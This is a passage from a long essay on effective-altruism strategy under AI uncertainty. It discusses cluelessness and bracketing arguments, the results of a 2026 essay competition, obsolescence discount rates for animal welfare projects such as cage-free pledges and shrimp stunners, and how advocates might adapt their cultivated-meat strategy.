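All of this depends on rejecting single probabilities, because someone who assigns one to every outcome can compare any two actions without bracketing. Greaves and MacAskill don't take a stand on whether imprecise beliefs are ever reasonable, but they doubt that any reasonable degree of imprecision would undermine strong longtermism. They don't think a reasonable person's set of probabilities includes even one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 (one life per $100,000), a much worse rate than bednets achieve. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, given how many ways such work could backfire.

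The disagreement came up again in the comments on *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026), the call for entries to an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument. A reader called Arepo objected that the argument against single probabilities comes down to a feeling that they are arbitrary. Arepo added that people have no better alternative and that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions. DiGiovanni answered that choosing one number out of many, with no reason for that one, is literally arbitrary, and that the lack of a better alternative doesn't make it a good method.

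Each of them seems right about a different range of decisions. The forecasters who predicted AI's abilities a year ahead gave exact numbers, and comparing those numbers with events showed which methods worked. Nobody can make that comparison for the chance that a kinder chatbot in 2027 leads to better treatment of animals in a transformed world, so an exact number for that chance has no track record behind it. The short-term success of precise estimates is a reason to use them for questions such as whether a legislature will ban cultivated meat. It gives little support to using them for effects after the transition, which the expected-value objection requires.

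DiGiovanni points out that it matters which part of the argument people reject. If they think bracketing is acceptable, they should probably favour near-term causes. If they think everyone should form a best guess about all the consequences, they have to include the strange and distant ones, not just those that come easily to mind. If they think cautious plans such as saving money survive the argument, they should follow those plans rather than fund whatever they funded before. People who are clueless about total consequences still have reasons to act, because they can value honesty and compassion, which don't depend on adding up consequences over the whole future.

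### The 2026 competition

The competition attracted 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, another author of the bracketing paper. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds. No entry won the special prize of up to $50,000 for an essay that could change the whole debate. Two of the three judges had helped to develop the ideas being challenged, so their verdict is weak evidence that the ideas are correct, though it does suggest that nobody produced an easy refutation.

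Thornley (2026) won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Thornley imagines a choice between saving 100 people if some claim is true, saving 100 if it is false, and saving 1 for certain. If the chooser has no idea whether the claim is true, neither bet is better than saving 1 person at every probability the claim could have. But tossing a coin to decide which bet to take saves 50 people in expectation however likely the claim is, so it is better than saving 1. A clueless person is therefore justified in preferring some actions to others.

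Thornley shows more generally that any action that isn't best on at least one probability in a person's set is worse than some random mixture of other actions. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on some probability in the set, such as the number the person would give if forced to name one. This is almost the same as acting on a best guess. If Thornley is right, an advocate whose best guess favours work on AI may go ahead with it, and premise 2 loses much of its force.

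It is hard to tell which actions qualify. Thornley proposed a test that compares an action with slight variants of it. Giving $5 to Make-A-Wish would fail, for instance, because no amount of reflection could show that it is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this shows only that giving $5 isn't better than those alternatives, while the argument requires it to be worse, and Thornley accepted that the test doesn't work. Clifton objected more broadly that an action can be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one view of the future and a disaster on another, under which the same person should leave and campaign for a pause. Being best on a single view seems too weak a reason to override everything else a person believes.

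*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) shared second prize with *Impartial Partially*. Vinding objects to the rule that one action is better than another only if it is better under every probability assignment considered. Suppose a project's effect could be anything from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing an enormous amount of it. Under this rule, nobody can say that the project is better than doing nothing. Vinding proposes that betterness should come in degrees. One simple measure subtracts the midpoint of the second action's range of expected values from the midpoint of the first's, then divides by half the sum of the ranges' widths. A result near 1 strongly favours the first action, and one near −1 the second.

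Surprisingly, this measure strongly favours the wish in the donation example. The range for nets, −60 to 15, has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, and the wish scores exactly 6, so the measure is (−22.5 − 6) ÷ 37.5, or −0.76. The far-future effects that bracketing removed now determine the result, based on a range that Kollin and colleagues made up. Vinding offers the formula only as an illustration and thinks that better ones may exist. But any graded rule needs some idea of where the ends of the range lie, and DiGiovanni and Clifton both reply that for effects across the whole future, even the ends are hopelessly vague.

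The measure rates near-term work more favorably when the long-term effects are evenly balanced. If a project does a certain amount of good now, and its later effects could be good or bad by up to 1,000 times as much, its degree of betterness over doing nothing is 1 in 1,000. That is positive, but it gives a donor very little basis for a decision. Vinding recommends doing research to improve such estimates and building up money and people that altruists can redirect later. DiGiovanni thinks these same capacity-building plans have unknown effects on lock-in.

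In a comment on the announcement, West said that cluelessness was among the strongest objections to his work. He also wrote one of the essays on the judges' shortlist.

### Clifton's change of work

Clifton acted on these arguments in January 2025, well before the competition, when he stopped leading the Center on Long-Term Risk. For six years he had thought that preventing vast future suffering was the most important thing in the world, and he said he felt a sense of loss when he changed his mind. He did not think his former colleagues should stop their work. By 2026 he was grants director at Macroscopic Ventures, which paid for the competition's prizes.

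The Center's new managing director was Tristan Cook, who in 2022 had urged funders of near-term causes to consider AGI timelines. Cook and Mia Taylor, the interim research director, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They remained convinced that the Center should continue, and planned to refine its strategy in light of the criticism. The two sides had much the same evidence about AI, but disagreed about how confident a person needs to be about whether an action will help or harm before taking it.

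Clifton doubts that animal welfare work escapes cluelessness, and that doubt applies even to the shrimp stunners. A stunner might make shrimp farming more respectable and help it grow, or it might lead people to take the suffering of small animals seriously while they are deciding how AI should treat those animals. Someone who counts all of these effects is as clueless about the stunner as about AI safety research. Bracketing would still favour the stunner, because its direct benefit to the shrimp is clear.

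## How much to discount work that AI may make obsolete

A donor who uses bracketing counts a stunner's benefit to the shrimp, but still has to decide how many years of it to count. Premise 3 implies counting every year before the transition and none after it. Since nobody knows when the transition will come, a better method than picking a cutoff date is to give later years less weight, because the work is more likely to have stopped mattering by then.

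### The formula

A project's value is the sum, over all future years, of its benefit in each year times the probability that it still matters in that year:

V = Σ b(t) × S(t)

Here b(t) is how much better the project would make things in year t if the world stayed roughly as it is. S(t) is the probability that, by year t, the world has not changed so much that the project has no effect. The obsolescence rate, h, is the yearly probability of such a change. If h is constant, S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

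If a project has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year, it has a 59% chance of still mattering after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after 20. Half of such projects are obsolete after 6.6 years. A project that would otherwise produce one unit of benefit every year forever is worth 9 units (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). The discount reflects only the chance that today's work will make no difference to hens in 2040, and doesn't imply that their comfort matters less than that of hens today.

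A forecast of when AI will make a project obsolete can be converted into an annual discount rate. If the project has an even chance of lasting m years, the constant rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/m). Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years away, which gives 5.6% a year if work becomes obsolete when transformative AI arrives. If the project has an even chance of lasting only three years, the rate is 21%. In a comment on Lizka and West's review, Vasco Grilo preferred 3%, since he found it plausible that AI will be able to do all remote work in about 20 years. At 3%, half of all projects are obsolete after 23 years.

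The delay before a project achieves anything matters a great deal because it reduces the chance of any benefit. The table shows the chance that each of three projects will still matter when its delay ends, with all delays starting in December 2026.

| Project | Delay | 3% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stunner for a shrimp producer | 19 months | 95% | 85% | 57% |
| A new corporate cage-free pledge | 4 years | 89% | 66% | 24% |
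| The leaked EU cage ban, in full effect | 14 years | 65% | 23% | Under 1% |

It is sometimes easy to overlook how long an intervention takes to help animals. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (Hazo, 2025) points out that persuading Americans to eat less beef may help no cattle for 18 to 22 months. Beef cattle live that long, so farmers have already largely settled the supply for that period, and lower demand mainly lowers the price at first. Chickens raised for meat live only a few weeks, but they come from several generations of breeding birds, and producers take time to shrink those flocks. One reader who works on corporate campaigns thought some other delays were shorter than Hazo suggested. Many companies began carrying out their cage-free pledges in stages well before the deadline, so a pledge with a four-year deadline may help some hens much sooner.

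Donors who compare whole causes sometimes apply a single discount to all the work in a cause. In May 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its model takes 40% off the value of animal welfare work because AI might disrupt it (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The staff chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. At a 10% obsolescence rate, 40% is about right for benefits that arrive in five years, too much for earlier ones and too little for later ones. A flat discount therefore can't help a donor choose between a stunner and a cage ban. Rethink Priorities would like to improve the estimate by looking at when each cause's effects occur.

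### Cage-free pledges in Poland

The choice of discount rate can change an estimate severalfold. Anima International paid the researcher Saulius Šimčikas to evaluate its work in Poland, including its campaigns for cage-free pledges. For each future year, Šimčikas estimated how many more of a company's hens would live outside cages because of the campaigns, and multiplied this by the probability that such pledges would still be relevant. The pledges could become irrelevant if there were a global catastrophe, if cultivated meat replaced farming, or if breeders produced animals that don't suffer.

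Šimčikas put the yearly chance of such a change at 1.5% until 2049, 2.5% from 2050 to 2150 and 1% after that. Compounded, these rates give a 69% chance that the pledges are still relevant after 25 years and a 50% chance after 37. The rates are based partly on a public forecast that farmers would slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as now, but only 12% as many in 2122. Šimčikas later thought the estimate could have allowed more for human extinction.

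Lizka and West redrew this curve to allow for AI, and the median fell from 37 years to 9. They call their version oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it. But they feel fairly strongly that advocates should use some such discount, even one as simple as 10% a year.

A constant 10% rate would give a median of 6.6 years, not 9. For the median to be 9, the rate has to average about 7.4% over those nine years. Perhaps the rate starts low and rises, which would make sense if AI is unlikely to upend egg farming in the next year or two. Or perhaps the 9 is a mean. At 10% a year, the average project lasts 9 full years, although half are obsolete after 6.6, because a few long-lived projects raise the average. The mean is more useful here, since a steady benefit is worth its yearly amount times the average number of years it lasts.

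The fall from 37 years to 9 overstates how much AI reduces the value of a pledge. A pledge can be relevant without making a difference, because the European Union might have banned cages anyway. Šimčikas's rough guess, based on conversations with advocates, was that a ban might take effect around 2055, about 30 years after a typical pledge fell due. The leaked draft would end the use of cages by 2040, only 15 years after. Suppose a pledge keeps a company's hens out of cages from 2025 until the ban and makes no difference afterwards. These are the years of benefit left after discounting:

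| Ban takes full effect | Šimčikas's rates | 10% a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2055 | 24 years | 8.6 years | 64% |
| 2040 | 13 years | 7.1 years | 46% |

The sooner a ban would have come anyway, the less value the pledge can lose to AI. The same is true of any work that speeds up a change that would have happened anyway, because its benefits are concentrated in the early years, which a high obsolescence rate affects least.

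### Cut-offs

A cut-off is simpler than a yearly discount rate, because the donor counts all benefits for a fixed number of years and none afterwards. Lizka and West's crude rule, for example, ignores benefits that take more than ten years to arrive. The table compares Grilo's figures for a shrimp stunner, and for saving the life of someone who would live another 70 years, with the results of a constant 10% rate.

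| Share of value that remains | 5-year cut-off | 10-year cut-off | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp stunner | 34% | 84% | About 50% |
| Saving a life | 7% | 14% | 13% |

The stunner's value depends heavily on where the cut-off falls, which is a reason to distrust cut-offs when nobody knows the date of the transition to within five years. The comparison between the two rows varies less, with the stunner's value relative to the saved life rising by a factor of about four to six under all three methods. This holds only if the years a person lives after the transition count for nothing.

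A cut-off can also lead to the wrong choice. In a comment on Hazo's post, West compared a project that helps 4 animals a year indefinitely with one that helps 5 a year for ten years. The lasting project helps more animals if farming becomes irrelevant in 20 years (80 versus 50), but fewer if that happens in ten (40 versus 50).

The lasting project can be the better choice even for someone who expects farming to become irrelevant within ten years. Suppose the obsolescence rate is a constant 10%, so farming will probably be irrelevant within seven years. The lasting project is then worth 36 animals and the temporary one 29. The lasting project stays ahead unless the rate is above about 15%. Its advantage comes from futures in which farming continues for much longer than expected, which a cut-off leaves out.

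### Uncertainty about the rate

The distant future matters even more when the rate at which AI makes projects obsolete is uncertain. Suppose a donor thinks there is an even chance that AI will change the world quickly, making 30% of remaining projects obsolete each year, or slowly, making only 2% obsolete. After 20 years, a project has almost no chance of still mattering in the fast case and a 67% chance in the slow case, which averages to 33%.

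Averaging the two rates instead would greatly undervalue a project's benefits. At the average rate of 16% a year, a project has only a 3% chance of still mattering after 20 years. Over the whole future, a steady benefit of one unit a year is worth about 26 units if the donor correctly averages the outcomes, but about 5 if the donor averages the rates.

Averaging the rates is a mistake because it ignores what the donor would learn over time. If the world is still much the same after five years, the probability of the slow case rises from 50% to 84%. The donor should then expect about 6% of the remaining projects to become obsolete in the next year, rather than 16%. After 20 years without a transformation, the rate should be close to 2%.

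The effect holds even if slow change is unlikely. With only a 10% chance of slow change, a project still has a 7% chance of mattering after 20 years, compared with 0.2% at the average rate. Ord's forecast has the same long tail. If transformative AI had a constant 5.6% chance of arriving each year, the chance of it taking more than a century would be only 0.3%, but Ord's interval puts that chance at about 10%.

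This is a good reason not to set the value of slow work at zero, but it doesn't show that slow work is the best choice. Slow work achieves almost nothing if change is fast, so anyone who chooses it is betting on slow change. The size of the tail also depends on how likely slow change is. After METR's report on Anthropic, many AI forecasters would think an even chance of slow change is far too high, though some of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed might think it too low.

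### What might happen to the McDonald's pledge

All of these calculations treat a project as worthless once the transition has happened. Lewis Bollard's six futures for the McDonald's cage-free pledge test that assumption, and Michael Dickens, another commenter on the review, gave probabilities for them:

| Future in 2050 | Would the pledge matter? | Dickens's probability |
|---|---|---|
| No physical humans are left | No | 65% |
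| Humans remain, but food has changed completely | No | 15% |
| The world has changed radically, and people eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's | No | Low |
| The world has changed radically, but McDonald's survives | Yes | Low |
| AGI turns out to be more like the internet | Yes | About zero |
| AGI has not arrived | Yes | 15% |

The 65% combines a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 15% chance that people become digital minds or something similar. The figures leave about 5% for the two futures in which the world changes radically but people eat much the same food.

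Dickens thought that even the weakest AGI would let people run many copies of a world-class researcher, and that this would matter far more than the internet has. Dickens also expected life a decade after transformative AI to differ from ours as much as ours differs from life a thousand years ago, when nobody could have imagined McDonald's.

Yet on these figures the pledge has a 15 to 20% chance of still mattering in 2050, while a constant 10% annual rate would give it only a 7% chance. Dickens gave humanity an even chance of dying out by then, but still implied an obsolescence rate of only 6 to 7% a year. Dickens also agreed with Bollard that advocates shouldn't discount ordinary animal welfare work to zero.

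Michael St Jules doubted the comparison with the Middle Ages. Values can change completely in a thousand years, but ten years after the transition most of the same people would still be alive, with the tastes they grew up with. St Jules suspected that values change mainly because new generations replace old ones, so longer lives might preserve old habits. This is a fair point about what people will want to eat, but it supports the pledge less, because people could keep buying the same food after companies had found a way to make it without hens or, as West expected, without cages.

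St Jules also suggested that advocates who got rich investing in AI could pay farms to stop using cages. Such payments would lower b(t), the difference the pledge makes, without changing S(t).

In September 2025, the economist Zach Groff questioned how soon the pledge would become irrelevant. He saw a more than 50% chance that AGI's impact is over ten years away or not that radical. At a 10% annual obsolescence rate, the pledge would have a 35% chance of still being relevant after ten years, so Groff's estimate implies a rate below 6.7%. Groff wrote this more than a year before METR's report, and the case for a higher rate is stronger now.

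The formula can allow for work that outlasts the transition. Let q be the chance that a project still does predictable good afterwards. S(t) equals the chance that the transition hasn't happened by year t, plus q times the chance that it has. Premise 3 sets q at zero. If the transition has a 10% chance of happening each year, raising q from zero to 10% raises S from 73% to 76% after three years, and from 12% to 21% after 20 years. A small chance of outlasting the transition therefore matters little for quick work, but it can raise the later benefits of slow work by more than 70%.

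On Dickens's figures, q for the McDonald's pledge is at most about 6%, because the world changes radically in 85% of futures and McDonald's survives in no more than 5%. Premise 3 is therefore close enough to true for this pledge. For other work, q could be higher and would also need its own yearly discount, as in Tarsney's model of the far future. Otherwise, a benefit that outlasted the transition would count forever.

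### How long laws last

Laws might outlast the transition more often than corporate pledges do, and there is some evidence of how long laws last in ordinary times. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023) covers more than 800 policies that voters in American states have narrowly accepted or rejected since 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 51% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49%, so later differences between the policies that passed and those that failed should mostly be due to the result of the vote.

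A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, against just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed within a few years or decades, after which the gap closed more slowly. Groff estimated that half of the effect of winning a vote remains after about 50 years. Because the effect fades more slowly over time, a win probably keeps a policy in place for at least 100 extra years on average. Evaluators in effective altruism had typically assumed about five extra years.

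Groff found similar results across policy topics and, in smaller samples, for laws passed by Congress and referendums abroad. The best explanation seems to be that people stop paying attention to a policy after the vote. Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds or that policies created their own support. Policies likely to attract more interest later were somewhat less durable, which favours work on neglected subjects. When proposals left more room for negotiation, a weaker version often passed later, so the original win made less difference.

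Grilo objected that evaluators might use a short period to account for other factors that reduce a policy's benefit over time. Groff partly agreed and would accept 50 to 100 years instead of 150, but still thought five to ten years was far too short.

These results may not carry over to a world with transformative AI. A law can stay in force after it has stopped mattering, as a cage ban would if nobody kept hens. Groff noted that AI might "upend everything", and that technology may now limit a policy's effect more than repeal does. American laws survived two world wars and the Depression, but so did the courts and legislatures that maintained them. If laws last mainly because people lose interest in them, an AI transition could revive that interest. It would give people reasons to reopen settled questions, and AI could make it easier for an industry to find old rules it dislikes and campaign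 against them.

The study also gives advocates little evidence about McDonald's. Groff had no comparable data on corporate policies, which companies can drop without a vote, and guessed that they are less durable than laws.

If AI is likely to change the world soon, how long a law's effect lasts makes little difference to its value. Losing half of an effect over 50 years means losing about 1.4% a year. With an annual obsolescence rate of 10% as well, a law that helps the same number of animals each year is worth 7.9 years of benefit. If its effect took 100 years to halve, it would be worth 8.4. With a 2% obsolescence rate, the same change would raise its value from 29 years to 36. Groff's evidence is therefore most useful to people who think slow change is a serious possibility. It gives them a strong reason to value a law more highly than a pledge that helps as many animals next year.

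### How much better slow work has to be

Long-term work can still be worth choosing if it would do enough good. In March 2026, one animal advocate argued that few people think there is less than a 10% chance that the world will stay much the same for ten years. The advocate concluded that long-term work is still the better choice if it does more than five times as much good as short-term work.

Suppose quick work is certain to help 100 animals, and slow work has a 10% chance of still mattering. To do more good in expectation, the slow work has to help more than ten times as many animals when it succeeds, or more than 1,000. If it would help only five times as many, or 500, its expected benefit would be 50 animals, half that of the quick work.

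But quick work is rarely certain, because it too can become obsolete before it takes effect. The break-even, meaning how many times as much good the slow work must do to match the quick work, is the quick work's chance of still mattering divided by the slow work's chance. A 10% chance after ten years implies a constant obsolescence rate of about 21% a year. At that rate, work that takes effect after one year has a 79% chance of still mattering, so ten-year work has to do about eight times as much good. Work that takes effect after three years has only a 50% chance, so the break-even falls to about five times. The advocate's figure is therefore right for a comparison with a typical corporate pledge, but too low for one with something like pain relief medicine.

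These multiples apply to what the work would achieve if the world stayed much the same. If a donor has already multiplied the slow work's benefit by its 10% chance of being relevant, any advantage in expected value is enough to favor it. Requiring a tenfold advantage as well would discount the same risk twice.

Slow projects also often have a low chance of success even ignoring AI. Šimčikas found that almost all the expected benefit of Anima's campaign for meat chickens came from a 3% chance that slower-growing breeds, which suffer less, would become standard in Poland. If that change also had only a 10% chance of still mattering when it arrived, the combined chance would be 0.3%. But Šimčikas estimated that success would affect about 13.4 billion chickens, so the expected number affected would still be about 40 million.

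## Why strategy should change even if AI cannot be influenced

An obsolescence rate can only lower a project's value, but AI might also make some work more valuable. People who can't influence AI still have to choose between work that will lose value and work that will gain it. Harris makes this argument briefly in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, writing that even if advocates can't influence how transformative AI turns out, their strategies "should usually still change".

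A farmer can't affect whether next summer will be dry, but one who expects a drought plants millet instead of maize. The change makes sense as long as the two crops do differently in dry and wet years.

### Choosing when the odds are fixed

To compare actions, one can list the possible worlds, such as one in which transformative AI arrives within 15 years and one in which it doesn't. The value of an action is its average payoff across those worlds:

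V(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of world s, and U(a, s) is how much good action a does in that world. The best action is the one with the highest V. P(s) would depend on the action if people could influence AI, but it is the same for every action if they can't. Even then, U(a, s) can vary from world to world, and so can the best action.

Suppose a charity can pay for research on cultivated meat or for removing barriers to its adoption, such as legal bans. These payoffs are invented for illustration:

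| | Without transformative AI | With transformative AI | Average if the chance of it is 20% | Average if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Removing barriers | 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 8 |

Without transformative AI, research does a lot of good because few other people are working on the remaining problems, but transformative AI would soon do the same research anyway. Removing barriers to cultivated meat does the most good when cheap cultivated meat exists and the barriers would block it.

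If p is the chance of transformative AI, research is worth 10 − 9p and removing barriers is worth 4 + 8p. The two are equal when p is 6/17, or about 35%. The charity should fund research if p is lower than that and work on barriers if p is higher, even though neither choice changes p.

A forecast can also be worth paying for when nobody can change the outcome. At 50%, the better choice without a forecast yields 8 units on average. A charity that knew which world was coming would get 10 half the time and 12 the other half, or 11 on average. A perfect forecast would therefore add 3 units, more than a third of what the charity could expect to achieve without it.

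The example assumes some influence over what AI does for animals, though none over AI itself. Someone who accepts premise 3, that present work has no predictable effects after the transition, might assign both projects zero value if transformative AI arrives. Research is then worth 10(1 − p) and removing barriers 4(1 − p), so research is worth more whatever the forecast. But the forecast still matters when comparing research with quick work that helps before the transition.

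ScienceMon, a biologist working on lung disease who donated to global health, reasoned this way in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (February 2025). ScienceMon felt unable to do anything about AI safety. If superintelligence came soon and went horribly, ScienceMon would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need much help by then. Both possibilities were reasons to give sooner. The two arguments about AI are therefore compatible, since focusing on near-term outcomes is itself a change of strategy for anyone who had planned to give steadily for decades.

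The counterargument requires only some grounds for thinking that AI will help one kind of work more than another. An advocate who has no idea how AI would affect either project can't fill in the table, and has no reason to move from research to barriers.

### Harris's alternatives

Harris lists six alternatives to business as usual. Some only involve adapting to AI, so they would make sense even if nobody could influence it, while others would be pointless in that case.

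| Alternative | Adaptation or influence |
|---|---|
| Aim harder for immediate results | Adaptation |
| Forecast the changes AI will bring, and prepare so that animals benefit from them | Adaptation to AI's course, with influence over its effects on animals |
| Build capacity | Adaptation |
| Make AI systems, or the people who control them, care more about animals | Influence |
| Work on the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer | Influence |
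| Work on AI safety for all beings that can suffer | Influence |

Work on AI welfare aims to change how companies and governments treat AI systems, so moving to it achieves nothing if nobody can change that treatment. The move may still look like adaptation, because an advocate would make it after concluding that AI systems might soon outnumber animals.

The second alternative includes work on barriers to cultivated meat, and Harris also mentions farming in space. In 2022 a programme in North Carolina called "Nuggets in Mars" set out to help teachers explain the future of animal farming in space, and researchers have looked into raising fish in space. Advocates could campaign now for laws against factory farms on other planets. Harris thinks the risk is fairly small, mainly because most people in the far future may be digital and not need to eat. Shifting towards defending cultivated meat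 seems more practical to Harris, and feasible for existing animal groups, though they would have to persuade their staff and funders.

Harris endorses several of Lizka and West's suggestions for building capacity, such as raising money from people who have invested in AI, and also suggests building up financial reserves. A group with reserves can act quickly at a decisive moment and worry less about what its funders think. Harris also supports training advocates to use AI, but warns that much of this training only makes existing plans more efficient, when the plans themselves need to change.

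*The Tsunami is Coming* (2025), by an animal campaigner who writes as Sandcastles, makes a similar distinction. The easiest response is to use AI to speed up existing campaigns. A harder one is to try strategies that used to need too many lawyers, programmers or scientists. The hardest is to ask what the movement should do differently if AI is about to upend the world. Speeding up existing campaigns may be worth doing, but it leaves the strategy unchanged and won't help a campaign that AI will make irrelevant.

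Another response is to change the goal. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* (2025) describes its author's earlier work as implicitly aiming, by 2100, to help end factory farming and to create a strong community of advocates for wild animals. Given an even chance of AGI within five to ten years, it proposes instead to make sure by 2030 that advanced AI and the people who control it are on the side of animals, while doing some other work in case AGI comes much later. The new goal mostly depends on being able to influence AI, so a person who thinks that is impossible could accept the earlier date but not the goal itself.

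### A breakthrough in cultivated meat

*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* (Bella, 2026) examines the case of cultivated, or "clean", meat in more detail. Bella wrote the post for a March 2026 debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, with help from Claude and ChatGPT. Bella estimates a more than 20% chance that, within about 15 years, transformative AI will produce a "technological roadmap" for making cultivated meat as cheap, tasty and convenient as ordinary meat.

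Transformative AI would probably speed up research in general, and Bella gives several reasons to think cultivated meat would benefit more than most technologies. The main obstacles are scientific and engineering problems, such as finding a cheap liquid to grow the cells in. The cells often divide every 20 to 70 hours, so an automated laboratory could run many rounds of experiments quickly. Teams could work on separate problems at the same time. Regulators mostly restrict selling the meat, not studying it. Factories and energy would still cost money, but Bella expects AI-driven manufacturing to make both much cheaper.

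Bella concludes that most current spending on alternatives to meat is misdirected, because it aims to speed up research by an amount that will be negligible compared with what AI does. A 20% chance alone doesn't support this conclusion. With the payoffs in the example above, research is still clearly the better choice at 20%, since human researchers would have to do the work in the other 80% of cases. Bella's conclusion holds only if the probability is higher or charitable funding for research achieves less without AI than the example assumes.

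AI might also make some research more valuable. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (Moulange and McAuliffe, 2026), a report for Rethink Priorities, examined what AI could do for the cultivated meat industry over the next five years if transformative AI does not arrive. It found that the main constraint is a lack of data. Companies keep their cell lines and recipes secret, and commercial-scale experiments are expensive, so AI models have little to learn from. Better models would get more out of any data that funders made public. A donor might therefore stop paying for research that AI will soon repeat and start paying for experiments that produce the data it needs. A sufficiently advanced AI could perhaps run those experiments itself, in which case this work would lose its value too.

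### Religious rules and sales bans

Bella emphasises that a roadmap would not end factory farming by itself, because somebody would have to build an enormous number of factories and people would have to choose the meat. Bella thinks work on adoption is probably among the most important things the animal movement can do now.

The first is religious certification. If cultivated meat isn't halal, up to 2 billion Muslims may not eat it. In May 2025, at a conference in Doha, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, conditionally approved cultivated meat. But the schools of Islamic law don't all agree, and companies' current production methods don't yet meet the conditions. Advocates could work with religious authorities and producers before companies build large factories, when changing the process would be cheaper.

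The second is sales bans. Bella counted seven American states that had banned cultivated meat permanently or temporarily. By June, Rethink Priorities counted eight, home to about 21.5% of Americans. Italy and Hungary have also banned it, and experts told Rethink Priorities that an EU-wide ban is a real risk. The temporary bans in Indiana and Texas run out in the summer of 2027, and sales there will then become legal unless legislators act. Campaigners have a better record of influencing decisions that are already due, like these, than of changing the general course of AI.

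AI would do little to remove these obstacles, at least in its present form. Rethink Priorities found that it could help with the biology and engineering, but had no obvious use against political opposition or consumers' distaste. Meat companies could also use any AI campaigning tools that advocates use. As AI takes over more of the science, work on politics and consumers is therefore likely to become relatively more neglected. This supports the direction of Bella's advice, and the argument doesn't depend on AI becoming transformative. But Rethink Priorities found little evidence about which political campaigns work, and recommends studying that before spending heavily.

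Removing barriers may also achieve less than Bella hopes. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* accepts an 80% chance that transformative AI leads to cultivated meat, but gives only a 40% chance that most meat would then come from something other than living animals. Together, these imply a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The main reason is that AI would make ordinary meat cheaper too. If a year's supply cost a very rich person $10 from animals and $10.25 from cells, price would not affect the choice. Few people say they would prefer the meat grown from cells. Shrimp would be especially hard to replace because they need less than two kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, so growing their cells in a tank might never be cheaper.

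These estimates assume that humans continue to exist in roughly their present form. They suggest that technology alone would not be enough, which makes work on adoption more important if it can succeed. Legalising cultivated meat doesn't make people want it, so a campaign to end a ban might have a large effect where many people are eager to buy it, and almost none where they find it disgusting.

### The claim that campaigns will get cheaper

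Bella also expects a roadmap to make other campaigns against factory farming "perhaps" 2 to 10 times more cost-effective. A legislator who would not vote to close farms today might do so if voters could buy equally good meat from elsewhere. Bella therefore argues that the movement should spend less now and invest more, much as people who expect house prices to fall put off buying a house.

The detailed calculation uses a rise of 2 to 5 times over 5 to 15 years, which Bella converts into an annual return of 4 to 40%. A doubling over 15 years is about 4.7% a year, and a fivefold rise over five years is about 38%. Ordinary investments return perhaps 4 to 7% a year after inflation, so waiting looks attractive, particularly since donors would also earn that return on the money they hold.

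But the 4 to 40% return applies only if the breakthrough happens. Suppose it has a 20% chance of happening within 15 years, and campaigns otherwise stay as cost-effective as they are now. Expected cost-effectiveness after 15 years is then 1.2 times today's level if a breakthrough would double it, 1.8 times if it would increase fivefold, and 2.8 times if it would increase tenfold. These are annual gains of about 1.2%, 4% and 7%. This is still a reason to wait, but a much weaker one than a 40% return.

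The comparison with house prices is also incomplete, because a family that waits can still live in the house, while a campaign 15 years from now can't help a hen that is alive today. Waiting is better only if the money eventually helps enough additional animals to make up for those it could have helped sooner.

Bella would keep some spending on animals' present welfare and prefers building capacity to saving money. New donors will probably bring money into animal welfare, so money would be less scarce, but they could not quickly create experienced campaigners, policy expertise or relationships with legislators. Bella expects a broad movement to be easier to build once the meat exists, and so favours training a small number of talented people first.

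Michael Dickens objected to both parts of this argument. Transformative AI would speed up research on everything, so returns on investment would rise as well, and Bella's 4 to 7% assumes that they won't. Dickens also argued that AI able to replace almost all human labour would replace campaigners and policy experts. Relationships with policymakers might keep their value for perhaps another two to five years, but they would be worth little if the policymakers became figureheads for AI, and Dickens thinks human extinction is the more likely outcome.

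Dickens's two objections together favour saving money over training staff, provided that people survive and the money still buys something. Higher returns would make saving more attractive, though they would give donors no special reason to save for animals rather than for another cause. If AI will replace campaigners, training people for work they could do for only a few years makes less sense. Staff capacity would be most useful if AI solved cultivated meat several years before it could run a political campaign. That is possible, because laboratory problems have clearer tests of success than politics does, but an organisation that trains campaigners for a breakthrough 15 years away is relying on such a gap.

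### Saving money to give later

The debate about whether to give now or later began long before the recent progress in AI. *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now* traced it back to 2007 and argued for holding money back if AGI might arrive gradually, because a gradual arrival would give donors time to invest during the transition and see where their money was needed.

OscarD, a commenter on Lizka and West's review, applied similar reasoning to animals. OscarD guessed that someone who cares about animals and thinks AGI is likely within ten years would do better to invest and give later than to donate now. The world after AGI will probably be so strange that it seems presumptuous to think people can allocate money better today than after they have seen how things turn out. OscarD also expected future values to very roughly reflect those of whoever is rich and powerful now,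 so making people who care about animals richer might itself be good for animals.

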